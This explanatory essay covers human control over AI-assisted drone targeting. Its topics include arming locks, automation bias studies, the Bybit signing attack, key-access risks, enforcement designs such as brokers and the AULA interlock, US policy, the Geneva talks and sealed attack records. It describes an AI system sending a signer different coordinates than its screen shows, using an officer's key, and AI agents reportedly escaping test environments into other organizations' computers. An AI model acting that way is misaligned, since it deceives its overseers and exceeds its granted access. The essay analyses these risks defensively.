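In the example of the valley, the officer chose the area herself and wrote her own order. Armies now hand some of this work to AI systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American corps using a targeting system called Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The lock checks the same signature whether a person or an AI system did the work, but the more an AI system has done, the less we can tell from the signature about what a human decided.

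### AI flies the munition

In the simplest arrangement, AI steers the drone and recognizes objects, while a person decides on the attack, writes the order and signs it. The lock provides its full protection as long as its hardware is separate from the targeting computer. No AI failure can then arm the warhead outside the valley or after 14:20, but the AI can still pick the wrong truck within those limits.

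An AI system that relays signed orders can't change them, but like a faulty mission computer, it can hold back a withdrawal. If it still passed on every renewal, the drone's order would stay valid until the officer's last signed renewal expired.

### AI proposes the target

An AI system might also search the drone's video, mark a truck as military and propose an attack, which the officer approves with her signature. The lock still guarantees that someone used her key to approve this order and that its limits apply. It can't show whether she examined the truck or just agreed with the computer. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice.

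Kahn and colleagues tested how readily future officers follow such advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

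The cadets changed their answers about 40 percent less often than the public, by either of the paper's two sets of figures. The rates are 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public in its tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its text.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated. The switching rates alone can't establish this, because changing an answer is the right response to good advice. The cadets had also classified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers.

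More worryingly, cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. Although trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, the researchers in this experiment randomized whether the advice was correct, so the label was no guide to its quality. A reassuring label could increase a targeting program's influence over officers in the same way.

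Experienced professionals also sometimes follow wrong AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI estimates improved the experts' overall performance, but in about 7 percent of cases, the experts dropped an initially correct judgment to follow wrong advice.

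The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, although the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors. Error size doesn't apply to an officer who can only approve or refuse an attack, so the result on frequency is more relevant to her. That result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from only 28 people, none of whom was under fire.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence or none. An officer approving an attack has a stake in it, but she may already have reviewed a hundred proposals that day.

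Teaching officers to distrust the computer could lead them to dismiss it when it is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. A better precaution is for the officer to classify the object before she sees the AI system's answer, as the cadets did. If the two answers differ, she or a colleague can look again.

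### AI writes the order and the screen

The officer has less protection if the AI system also writes the order and controls the screen she reads it on. Her screen might show the valley while her signing device receives the coordinates of the next village. If she signs, the lock will verify her signature and let the drone attack the village. The lock still guarantees that nobody altered the order after she signed it, that the order works for only one munition and that it will expire, but it can't guarantee that she saw the order she signed.

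Thieves exploited this weakness in February 2025 to rob Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion. The money was in a wallet that required at least three authorized people to sign each transaction. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the theft:

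1. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose web application Bybit used to manage its wallet. They altered the application's code so that it misbehaved only for Bybit.
2. When one of Bybit's signers approved a routine transfer, the code put the genuine data aside and sent a different transaction for signing.
3. Once it had the signature, the code put the genuine data back beside it. The next signer therefore probably also saw a routine transfer on the screen.
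4. With three valid signatures, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet, and they then emptied it.

The Bybit attackers didn't need to steal a private key or forge a signature. They also took care to stay unnoticed. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, which attributes the theft to North Korea, reports that they worked during the developer's normal hours.

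At least some of the signers used a hardware wallet, a small device that holds a private key and signs only after its owner confirms the transaction. According to the chief executive's account in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the web page showed a legitimate transaction while the malicious data went to such a device. The signers could in principle have noticed the difference on the device, but Rivas and colleagues explain why this was hard. Some devices can't display such a message at all. Others show its outer layer but leave the instruction inside as a long string of digits and letters. The most important visible change was the operation type, which was 1 instead of 0. Even that might not have alarmed anyone, because Bybit had deliberately signed a transaction of the same type in January.

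### A display outside the AI system's control

An officer's signing device should therefore have its own small screen. It should decode the exact message it is about to sign and display the result, using software that the AI system cannot change. If the AI system sent the device the coordinates of the village, the small screen would show the village, even if the larger screen showed something else.

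This works well for a short order in a fixed format. An officer can easily read "munition 4071, military vehicles, 14:00 to 14:20" on a device the size of a phone. The area is harder to check, because a boundary with 40 corners has 80 coordinates and nobody can usefully check those by reading them. The device would have to draw the boundary on a stored map. Someone has to keep that map up to date, and if the AI system prepares the updates, the display is no longer fully independent of that system.

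Orders for many drones are even harder to check. If 20 drones have different areas, times and targets, the officer has to read 20 small maps or trust a summary. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet program that performed only the transfers Bybit needed, so that signers could read each transaction. An army could also limit each order to one simple area, even if this sometimes meant signing several orders for one mission.

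Rivas and colleagues also suggest a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. For a drone, the service could reject any order for an area outside the battalion's sector. It should also treat changes to the lock differently from attack orders. Bybit's signers used the same procedure to move money and to replace the program guarding it, so they gave up the whole wallet through an approval that looked harmless. A device that signs attack orders should not be able to sign messages that change which keys a munition accepts.

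An independent display confirms only the contents of the order. If an AI system has wrongly reported that the valley contains no civilians, the display will correctly show an order for the valley, and the officer may sign it because she believes the report.

The order can also depend on earlier steps that no longer appear in it. The AI system might first add a type of civilian truck to the list of military vehicles, and an hour later ask the officer to renew an order to attack military vehicles. The renewal would look routine and the display would show it correctly, but the order would now cover those trucks.

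*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch problems of this kind in office work. In one example, a user allows an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and asks permission to send the report to the auditor. Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four displays to decide on 12 permission requests, half of which were harmful.

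| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

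Better information clearly helped, but reviewers with the best display still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of those two displays.

The study was exploratory, and the rates for volunteers doing office tasks may not apply to officers, but they show the kind of trade-off an army might face. If 1 percent of 10,000 attack orders were harmful and officers behaved like these volunteers, officers using the best display would stop about 31 more harmful orders than those using the short description, but they would also reject about 580 more legitimate ones. At the volunteers' pace, one officer could review about 220 orders an hour with the short description and only 108 with the best display, so a commander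 who required 200 an hour would in effect rule out the best display.

People can also stop reviewing requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents working with users' files and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases the system approved actions automatically, which users let it do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

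### Two signers and one summary

Armies often require two people to approve a dangerous action. Suppose misleading information deceives each of two officers in 5 percent of cases. If their mistakes are independent, it deceives both in 0.25 percent of cases (0.05 × 0.05). That is 25 orders out of 10,000, compared with 500 for a single officer.

The second signature adds much less protection if both officers read the same AI summary. If false summaries cause all their mistakes, both officers will be wrong in the same 5 percent of cases. In practice, they will probably share some mistakes and make others separately.

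| Share of each officer's mistakes due to the common summary | Cases in which both are wrong | Number in 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 25 |
| One fifth | 1.2% | 116 |
| Half | 2.6% | 256 |
| All | 5% | 500 |

In the second row, the summary misleads both officers in 1 percent of cases. In the other 99 percent, each officer independently makes a mistake about 4 percent of the time, so both are wrong in only about 0.16 percent of cases. Even a modest shared source of error can therefore account for most of the remaining danger.

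Adding signatures doesn't reduce errors that come from a shared source. A third officer with independent information would reduce the 0.25 percent to about 0.01 percent, but a third officer reading the same false summary would leave the 5 percent unchanged. The three signatures at Bybit gave little protection because all three signers depended on one web application.

The second officer should therefore look at the original video before she sees the summary or the first officer's decision. A summary from another AI system is a weaker substitute, because the two systems may make the same mistakes. Looking at the video takes longer, so an army might require it only for attacks near civilians.

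### AI can reach the signing key

In the fourth arrangement, the AI system itself can sign orders. A commander might authorize a program to sign any order that meets conditions she has set, or the program might simply run on a computer that has access to her key.

The munition can't distinguish such a signature from one a person made after careful thought. In the toy example, the signature is 16 whether the officer studied the order for ten minutes, pressed a button without reading it, or was asleep while a program signed for her. Some real signatures also use a random number, but the calculation still doesn't record how anyone reached the decision.

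In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) warn of the same problem in office systems. If an AI agent uses a person's credential, every later log looks as if the person had acted. The obvious precaution is to give the program its own key, which headquarters could certify for renewals only. The lock would then reject any new attack order the program signed.

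This works only if the program can't also reach the officer's key. In 2026, AI agents at several companies got out of their test environments and into other organizations' computers, so an army shouldn't assume that an agent will use only the access its developers intended.

If an AI system gets hold of the officer's key, her certificate still limits what it can do, as it would limit a thief. But within those limits, the lock no longer guarantees that any human decided to arm a munition. If the certificate covers 100 munitions, the system could sign orders for all of them in less than a second.

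A hardware key that requires a physical act makes this harder. The private key stays inside a small device, which signs only when someone presses a button on it. Software on the connected computer can request a signature but can't press the button. If each press produces one signature and takes ten seconds, 100 orders take about 17 minutes, which gives other people time to notice. Most of this benefit disappears if one press can approve a whole batch.

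The press proves only that something pushed the button while the device held this message. Several important facts remain unproven:

- *Who pressed it.* A PIN or fingerprint reader makes it harder for a stranger to use the device, but a colleague may know the PIN.
- *What the person saw.* Without a trustworthy display, the message may differ from the one on the screen, as it did at Bybit.
- *Whether the person thought about it.* After 200 requests in a shift, pressing the button can become a reflex.
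- *Whether the person was free to refuse.* An officer with a gun to her head produces a perfectly valid signature.

A hardware key therefore mostly moves an army from the fourth arrangement back to the third. This is still a large improvement, because an AI system would have to deceive a person to cause an attack, rather than just run a program.

### Enforcement outside the AI system

Several proposals from 2026 assume that an AI system may be faulty or under an attacker's control, and put the limits on its authority where the system can't change them. Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's process the weakest kind. An arming lock should be separate from the targeting computer for the same reason.

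In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) require that an AI agent be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it, even if an attacker controls everything the agent produces. In their design, an agent that passes work to another agent can hand over only part of its own authority. A separate program, the broker, issues a new short-lived token for the smaller task and checks every action against it.

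In 2,000 simulated cases, an attacker took over the second agent. The attacker could perform all 8,100 possible actions when all the agents shared a credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. In another test, the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

The designers ran these tests themselves on a small program, and their company sells a related product. They also assume that nobody has compromised the broker. The figure of 1.5 actions is less reassuring when one of those actions could be an attack. An agent whose task is to sign attack orders for the valley can still sign a bad one without exceeding its authority.

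Oswal and Cadeddu describe a similar checkpoint but report no measurements of how well it works. They acknowledge that if the checkpoint refuses every action it can't verify, a technical failure there will also block legitimate actions. A command post with only one checkpoint could then lose the ability to issue orders to its whole fleet.

The most detailed proposal for military use is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). AULA would register each autonomous system under the legal person responsible for it and turn the system's mission plan into rules that software can enforce. Each rule accompanies a paragraph of the ordinary written order. A separate program, called a legal interlock, checks each proposed action against the rules before the system can carry it out.

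On a drone, a dedicated chip would enforce some of these rules. It would apply limits on area, time and target class even without a radio link. If headquarters withdrew the mission's authority, the chip would stop the drone once the message arrived. A drone out of contact would lose its authority when it reached the limits in the plan. Withdrawing an authorization would also cancel every authorization derived from it, so headquarters wouldn't need to name each drone in a swarm.

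AULA's main addition is a rule that can require both a commander and a legal officer for certain kinds of attack. It works in three steps:

1. The mission plan names the kinds of attack that need both officers.
2. Each officer has a separately managed legal interlock, which contributes one part of a credential only if it approves the attack.
3. The attack can go ahead only when both parts are present.

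A fault or break-in at one interlock therefore couldn't release the weapon. The legal officer and the commander may also notice different problems, which makes their mistakes less likely to coincide. But if both read the same AI summary, the calculation for two signers still applies.

Each officer's interlock issues the approval, and it can do so automatically if the attack satisfies rules that someone wrote in advance. Both approvals could then arrive within milliseconds without either officer having looked at the target. An army that wants a fresh decision from both people has to write that into the rules. Over the valley, this would require a working link to both officers at the moment of the attack, or approvals they gave before launch, which may be out of date.

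Blycha and colleagues admit that their design can't ensure that a person thinks before approving, though it would record a careless approval under that person's name. If too many requests arrived, the design could narrow the AI system's authority or require a second approver. The officers would still judge whether an attack distinguishes properly between soldiers and civilians and whether the expected harm is proportionate.

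No results show that the design would work in a weapon. Its main military example is an unarmed search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise, and the team has left the application to lethal weapons for another paper. Simulations of AI agents under AULA are under way, but the results aren't available yet. Blycha and colleagues say the design still needs a formal specification and an explicit account of which attackers it must withstand. Open questions include collusion between the parties whose systems check each other and a malicious operator of the central system.

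### Whoever holds the keys

As the last two problems suggest, any arming lock will open for whoever holds the keys, even someone with no right to them. If a faction seizes the headquarters that certifies officers' keys, it can certify its own supporters and withdraw the certificates of officers who oppose it. The munitions would then accept the faction's orders and reject the lawful government's.

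Autonomous munitions could make such a seizure easier. A faction that relies on infantry needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and many may refuse. A faction with 10,000 drones needs far fewer people, mainly those who can sign orders and load and launch the drones. If AI systems also prepare and sign the orders, even fewer people have a chance to refuse.

Short-lived certificates help the lawful government if the faction has captured only field units and not headquarters, because the faction's signing devices stop working when their certificates expire. If the faction controls headquarters, expiry helps the faction instead, because loyal officers can't renew their certificates.

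The army could split the headquarters key among five places and require any three to cooperate. A faction that held only two places couldn't issue new certificates. If each place were unavailable 5 percent of the time and the failures were independent, the army would be unable to issue certificates only about 0.1 percent of the time. But failures in a war are rarely independent. An enemy who destroyed any three of the five places would leave the lawful government unable to certify anyone, and its drones would become useless as the existing certificates ran out.

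## Legal requirements and proof of human command

An army that installed arming locks would exceed what the rules require. American policy requires human judgment over autonomous weapons but lets designers decide how to provide it, and no treaty deals specifically with such weapons. A lock would also be little proof of human command to outsiders, because the army that owns the munitions holds the keys and the logs.

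### What the American directive requires

The current text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains four requirements that bear on a lock:

- *Human judgment.* Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels" of it over the use of force.
- *Limits of time and place.* A weapon that can't finish its attack within the limits its commander intended must break off or get further input.
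- *Protection against interference.* The weapon needs "appropriate" protection against tampering and cyber attack. How much depends on the harm that an intruder or an unintended attack could cause.
- *Senior approval.* Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding.

In 2012, the Department of Defense wrote about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Its 2023 text refers instead to unauthorized parties interfering with the weapon, which also seems to cover an enemy who confuses a drone without commanding it. Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the limit on area was new in 2023. He adds that testing now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon meets the standards, rather than "ensure" that it does, which he calls a softer requirement.

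A lock could help with the first three requirements, but the directive doesn't mention codes, keys or signatures. A designer could instead enforce the time limit with a few lines of software, or by giving the drone only twenty minutes of fuel. For some homing munitions, the directive allows the use of tactics and training that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

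The directive could still give manufacturers a reason to install a lock. It states that a general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, is not a group selected by an operator. A drone built to carry out the officer's order against "military vehicles" is therefore an autonomous weapon and needs senior approval, while one intended to attack only the individual vehicles she selects is semi-autonomous and does not. A lock that accepted only orders for individual targets might help a manufacturer show that its drone is semi-autonomous, although the lock would still depend on the targeting computer to find the right vehicle.

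The deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive also exempts mines, so the XM204, which can attack vehicles on its own for up to 15 days, probably falls outside it.

### An overdue revision

The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update by September 3, 2026, and requires a review every year after that. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide.

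The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that kept the renewal keys for a drone's lock would have that ability, so the government would probably need to control the keys for an American lock.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks of quickly rewriting the autonomous weapons policy. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his warning that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident. If civilians or allied soldiers died, the host country might restrict American access to its bases. This risk gives the army a self-interested reason to want protection against forged commands.

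Congress may add its own requirements. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law and require human supervision, a way to stop an attack, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Liang thought the bill's passage through Congress was uncertain, and the House version gives the Pentagon more discretion.

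However, the Pentagon may be planning for less direct human control. In revised targeting guidance from April 2026, it foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

### The talks in Geneva

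International rules might one day set more specific limits. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's group of governmental experts agreed in its 2023 report that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. An authorization token could enforce most of these limits. The convention's mine protocol also sets a precedent for self-deactivation by requiring it of many mines.

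Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be legally binding. The conference did not settle this, and the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

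About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty. Diplomats said Russian complaints about procedure had also led to some formal sessions being cancelled, the Greek site InfoCom reports. Ukraine, which has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

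The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that humans can't meaningfully control. A lock could enforce restrictions on time and area, but not a ban on targeting people, because it would have to rely on the targeting computer to distinguish a person from a truck.

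Some observers and former officers think states should be ready to negotiate a treaty outside the convention. The opponents couldn't block it, but they wouldn't have to join it, just as the United States has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

### How old can an order be?

The American directive sets no maximum age for an order. If an officer signs an order in the morning and the drone attacks at noon, it is unclear whether the attack was under human command.

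Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that a human could take responsibility for such an attack in advance. She bases her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", people with military authority would specify beforehand what an autonomous weapon may do. They would prepare by working with the weapon in simulations, exercises and trials. A simulation could slow down a very fast system so that they could examine each decision, or speed up an underwater drone that does almost nothing for days.

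This idea is attractive because people often reason better when they aren't in a hurry. A commander who has spent a week with experts studying how a weapon behaves may make a better decision than an operator with seven seconds to look at a blurred picture. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous weapons are predictable enough for this to work, and she doesn't set the legal or operational limits that a real directive would need.

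The medical comparison has two weaknesses. A patient decides what others may do to her own body, while an officer decides what a weapon may do to people who have not agreed to it. A doctor reading the directive at the bedside can also notice that the situation differs from the one the patient had in mind, whereas on a drone out of contact, only software can check for such a difference.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, take the opposite view. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that includes scientists who want to restrict such weapons. They demand a human decision for every use of force. The commander must hold fire without enough information to distinguish fighters from civilians independently of a machine's assessment. They allow an exception for defences against incoming missiles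 and shells when humans can't react in time, but never for attacks on people.

An example from Just Security shows why the age of an order matters. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks, or whether the commander would be responsible if they attacked unlawfully. A lock could check that the order was still valid and that the drones were in the right area, but it couldn't determine whether a tank had belonged to the original formation.

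An order's age alone is a poor test, however, because some places change much faster than others. Suppose a civilian boat enters an empty stretch of sea once every 12 hours on average, while a civilian vehicle enters the valley once every ten minutes. If arrivals are random, the chance that at least one civilian has arrived since the officer looked is 39 percent for both a six-hour-old order at sea and a five-minute-old order in the valley.

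An order given hours ahead can be a reasonable form of human command when the officer can foresee what the weapon will meet, such as enemy warships in a closed area. It is a poor form of command for attacks on trucks in a valley where people live. Approving each attack separately is safer there, provided the person approving it has time to examine the target.

### Sealed records of each attack

If a treaty did require a human decision for each attack, other states would want evidence that armies were complying. Gubrud and Altmann propose that each army keep sealed records. For an armed drone that an operator controls from a console, the scheme would work as follows:

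1. The console stores the video and data that the operator sees, the commands he gives, and codes that identify him and his commander. A camera films the screen and his hands on the controls. The codes could be in physical keys that the two people must guard, and the weapon wouldn't work without them.
2. When the operator orders the attack, a device on the console stores the time and a hash of the last part of the record. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone may study how it works.
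3. Immediately after the attack, the console sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the drone. That box also notes when the drone fired and stores a hash of the drone's own data.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organization visit periodically, check the boxes, and copy the hashes and times. The army keeps the records themselves.
5. If evidence later suggests that the drone acted alone, the organization asks for the record of that attack, calculates its hash again and compares the two.

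In a toy version, the record might contain only the drone's number, 4071, and the time, 14:12. Written together, they make 40,711,412, and the hash could be the remainder when that number is divided by 97, which is 27. If someone later changed the time to 14:13, the remainder would be 28 and the inspectors would notice. But they would miss a change to 15:09, because 40,711,509 also leaves 27. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash.

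The inspectors also compare the times of the command and the shot, because a command can't have caused a shot that came before it. This requires accurate clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by about two and a half minutes in three months, so the clocks in two boxes that nobody had adjusted since the last quarterly inspection could differ by five minutes. The army would have to synchronize the clocks before each flight.

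The scheme protects secrets because the inspectors normally see only hashes. A leak of the inspectors' database would still show how many attacks took place and when, because it stores the times, so Gubrud and Altmann are slightly too optimistic when they write that it would reveal nothing but "strings of gibberish". The record also has to be hard to guess, as several seconds of video would be. If it contained only a drone number and a time of day, as in the toy version, a spy with a laptop could hash all 14.4 million combinations for a fleet of 10,000 drones and see which one matched.

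In an inquiry, the army could choose to reveal only selected details of the record. But if one hash covers the whole record, the inspectors need all of it to check the hash. The army should therefore hash each part separately and then hash the list of results. It can then show the operator's commands, for example, without showing what the drone's camera can see.

Loitering munitions are harder to inspect than drones that return, because the explosion destroys the munition's recording box. An arming lock could partly solve this by keeping the munition unarmed unless the order contained a hash from the console's box. As long as the lock worked, no attack could take place without a sealed record. But if an officer had authorized twenty minutes of attacks in a valley, the record would show that she had studied the valley, not that she had studied a truck attacked there.

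The number of munitions is another problem. Gubrud and Altmann want the treaty organization to register every remotely operated weapon and inspect its box periodically. Inspecting 300,000 drones at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than a year's work for 12 inspectors. Inspecting only the consoles would be much quicker.

### How a state could cheat

A state could build drones without glass boxes and never declare them. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that militarily powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which is difficult to hide on a large scale. They also proposed making soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations. Testing is easier to hide now, because a state can test targeting software on cheap drones that look like all its others. Examining wreckage may be a better safeguard, since armies already take apart the enemy drones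 they recover. A wreck without a box would suggest a violation, although the accused state could claim that its enemy had removed it.

Cheating is easier to detect among weapons that the state has declared. If 5 percent of a large number of consoles had altered boxes, a random check of 60 consoles would find at least one altered box about 95 percent of the time.

A state could also pass an inspection and install autonomous targeting software the next day. Gubrud and Altmann concede that the change might be as simple as flipping a software switch, and that proving no such switch exists is "virtually impossible". Their scheme therefore checks attacks instead of software. If a drone chose and attacked a target by itself, the army would have no matching record of a human command.

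This is a good answer as long as someone reports the attack and can tell whose drone it was. The army could still refuse to hand over the record, or claim to have lost it. Gubrud and Altmann would let other states take serious cases to the UN Security Council, but the United States and Russia can veto any action there.

The hardest trick to detect is a staged approval, in which the software chooses the target and tells a soldier when to press the button, so the boxes record a genuine human command just before the shot. To prevent this, Gubrud and Altmann propose standards for the people and the controls. The operator would have to make a deliberate, unmistakable movement to attack, and another to select the target if there was any doubt about which one he meant. He would also have to refuse to use a system that didn't give him real control.

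These standards would make an accidental approval less likely, but they can't ensure that the soldier considers the target. The video might show that he never looked at the screen. If he did look, it couldn't show whether he had examined the target or, through automation bias, accepted the computer's choice. The stored times could reveal the worst cases even if the video stayed secret. For example, if one console issued 200 attack commands in an hour, the operator had an average of 18 seconds for each.
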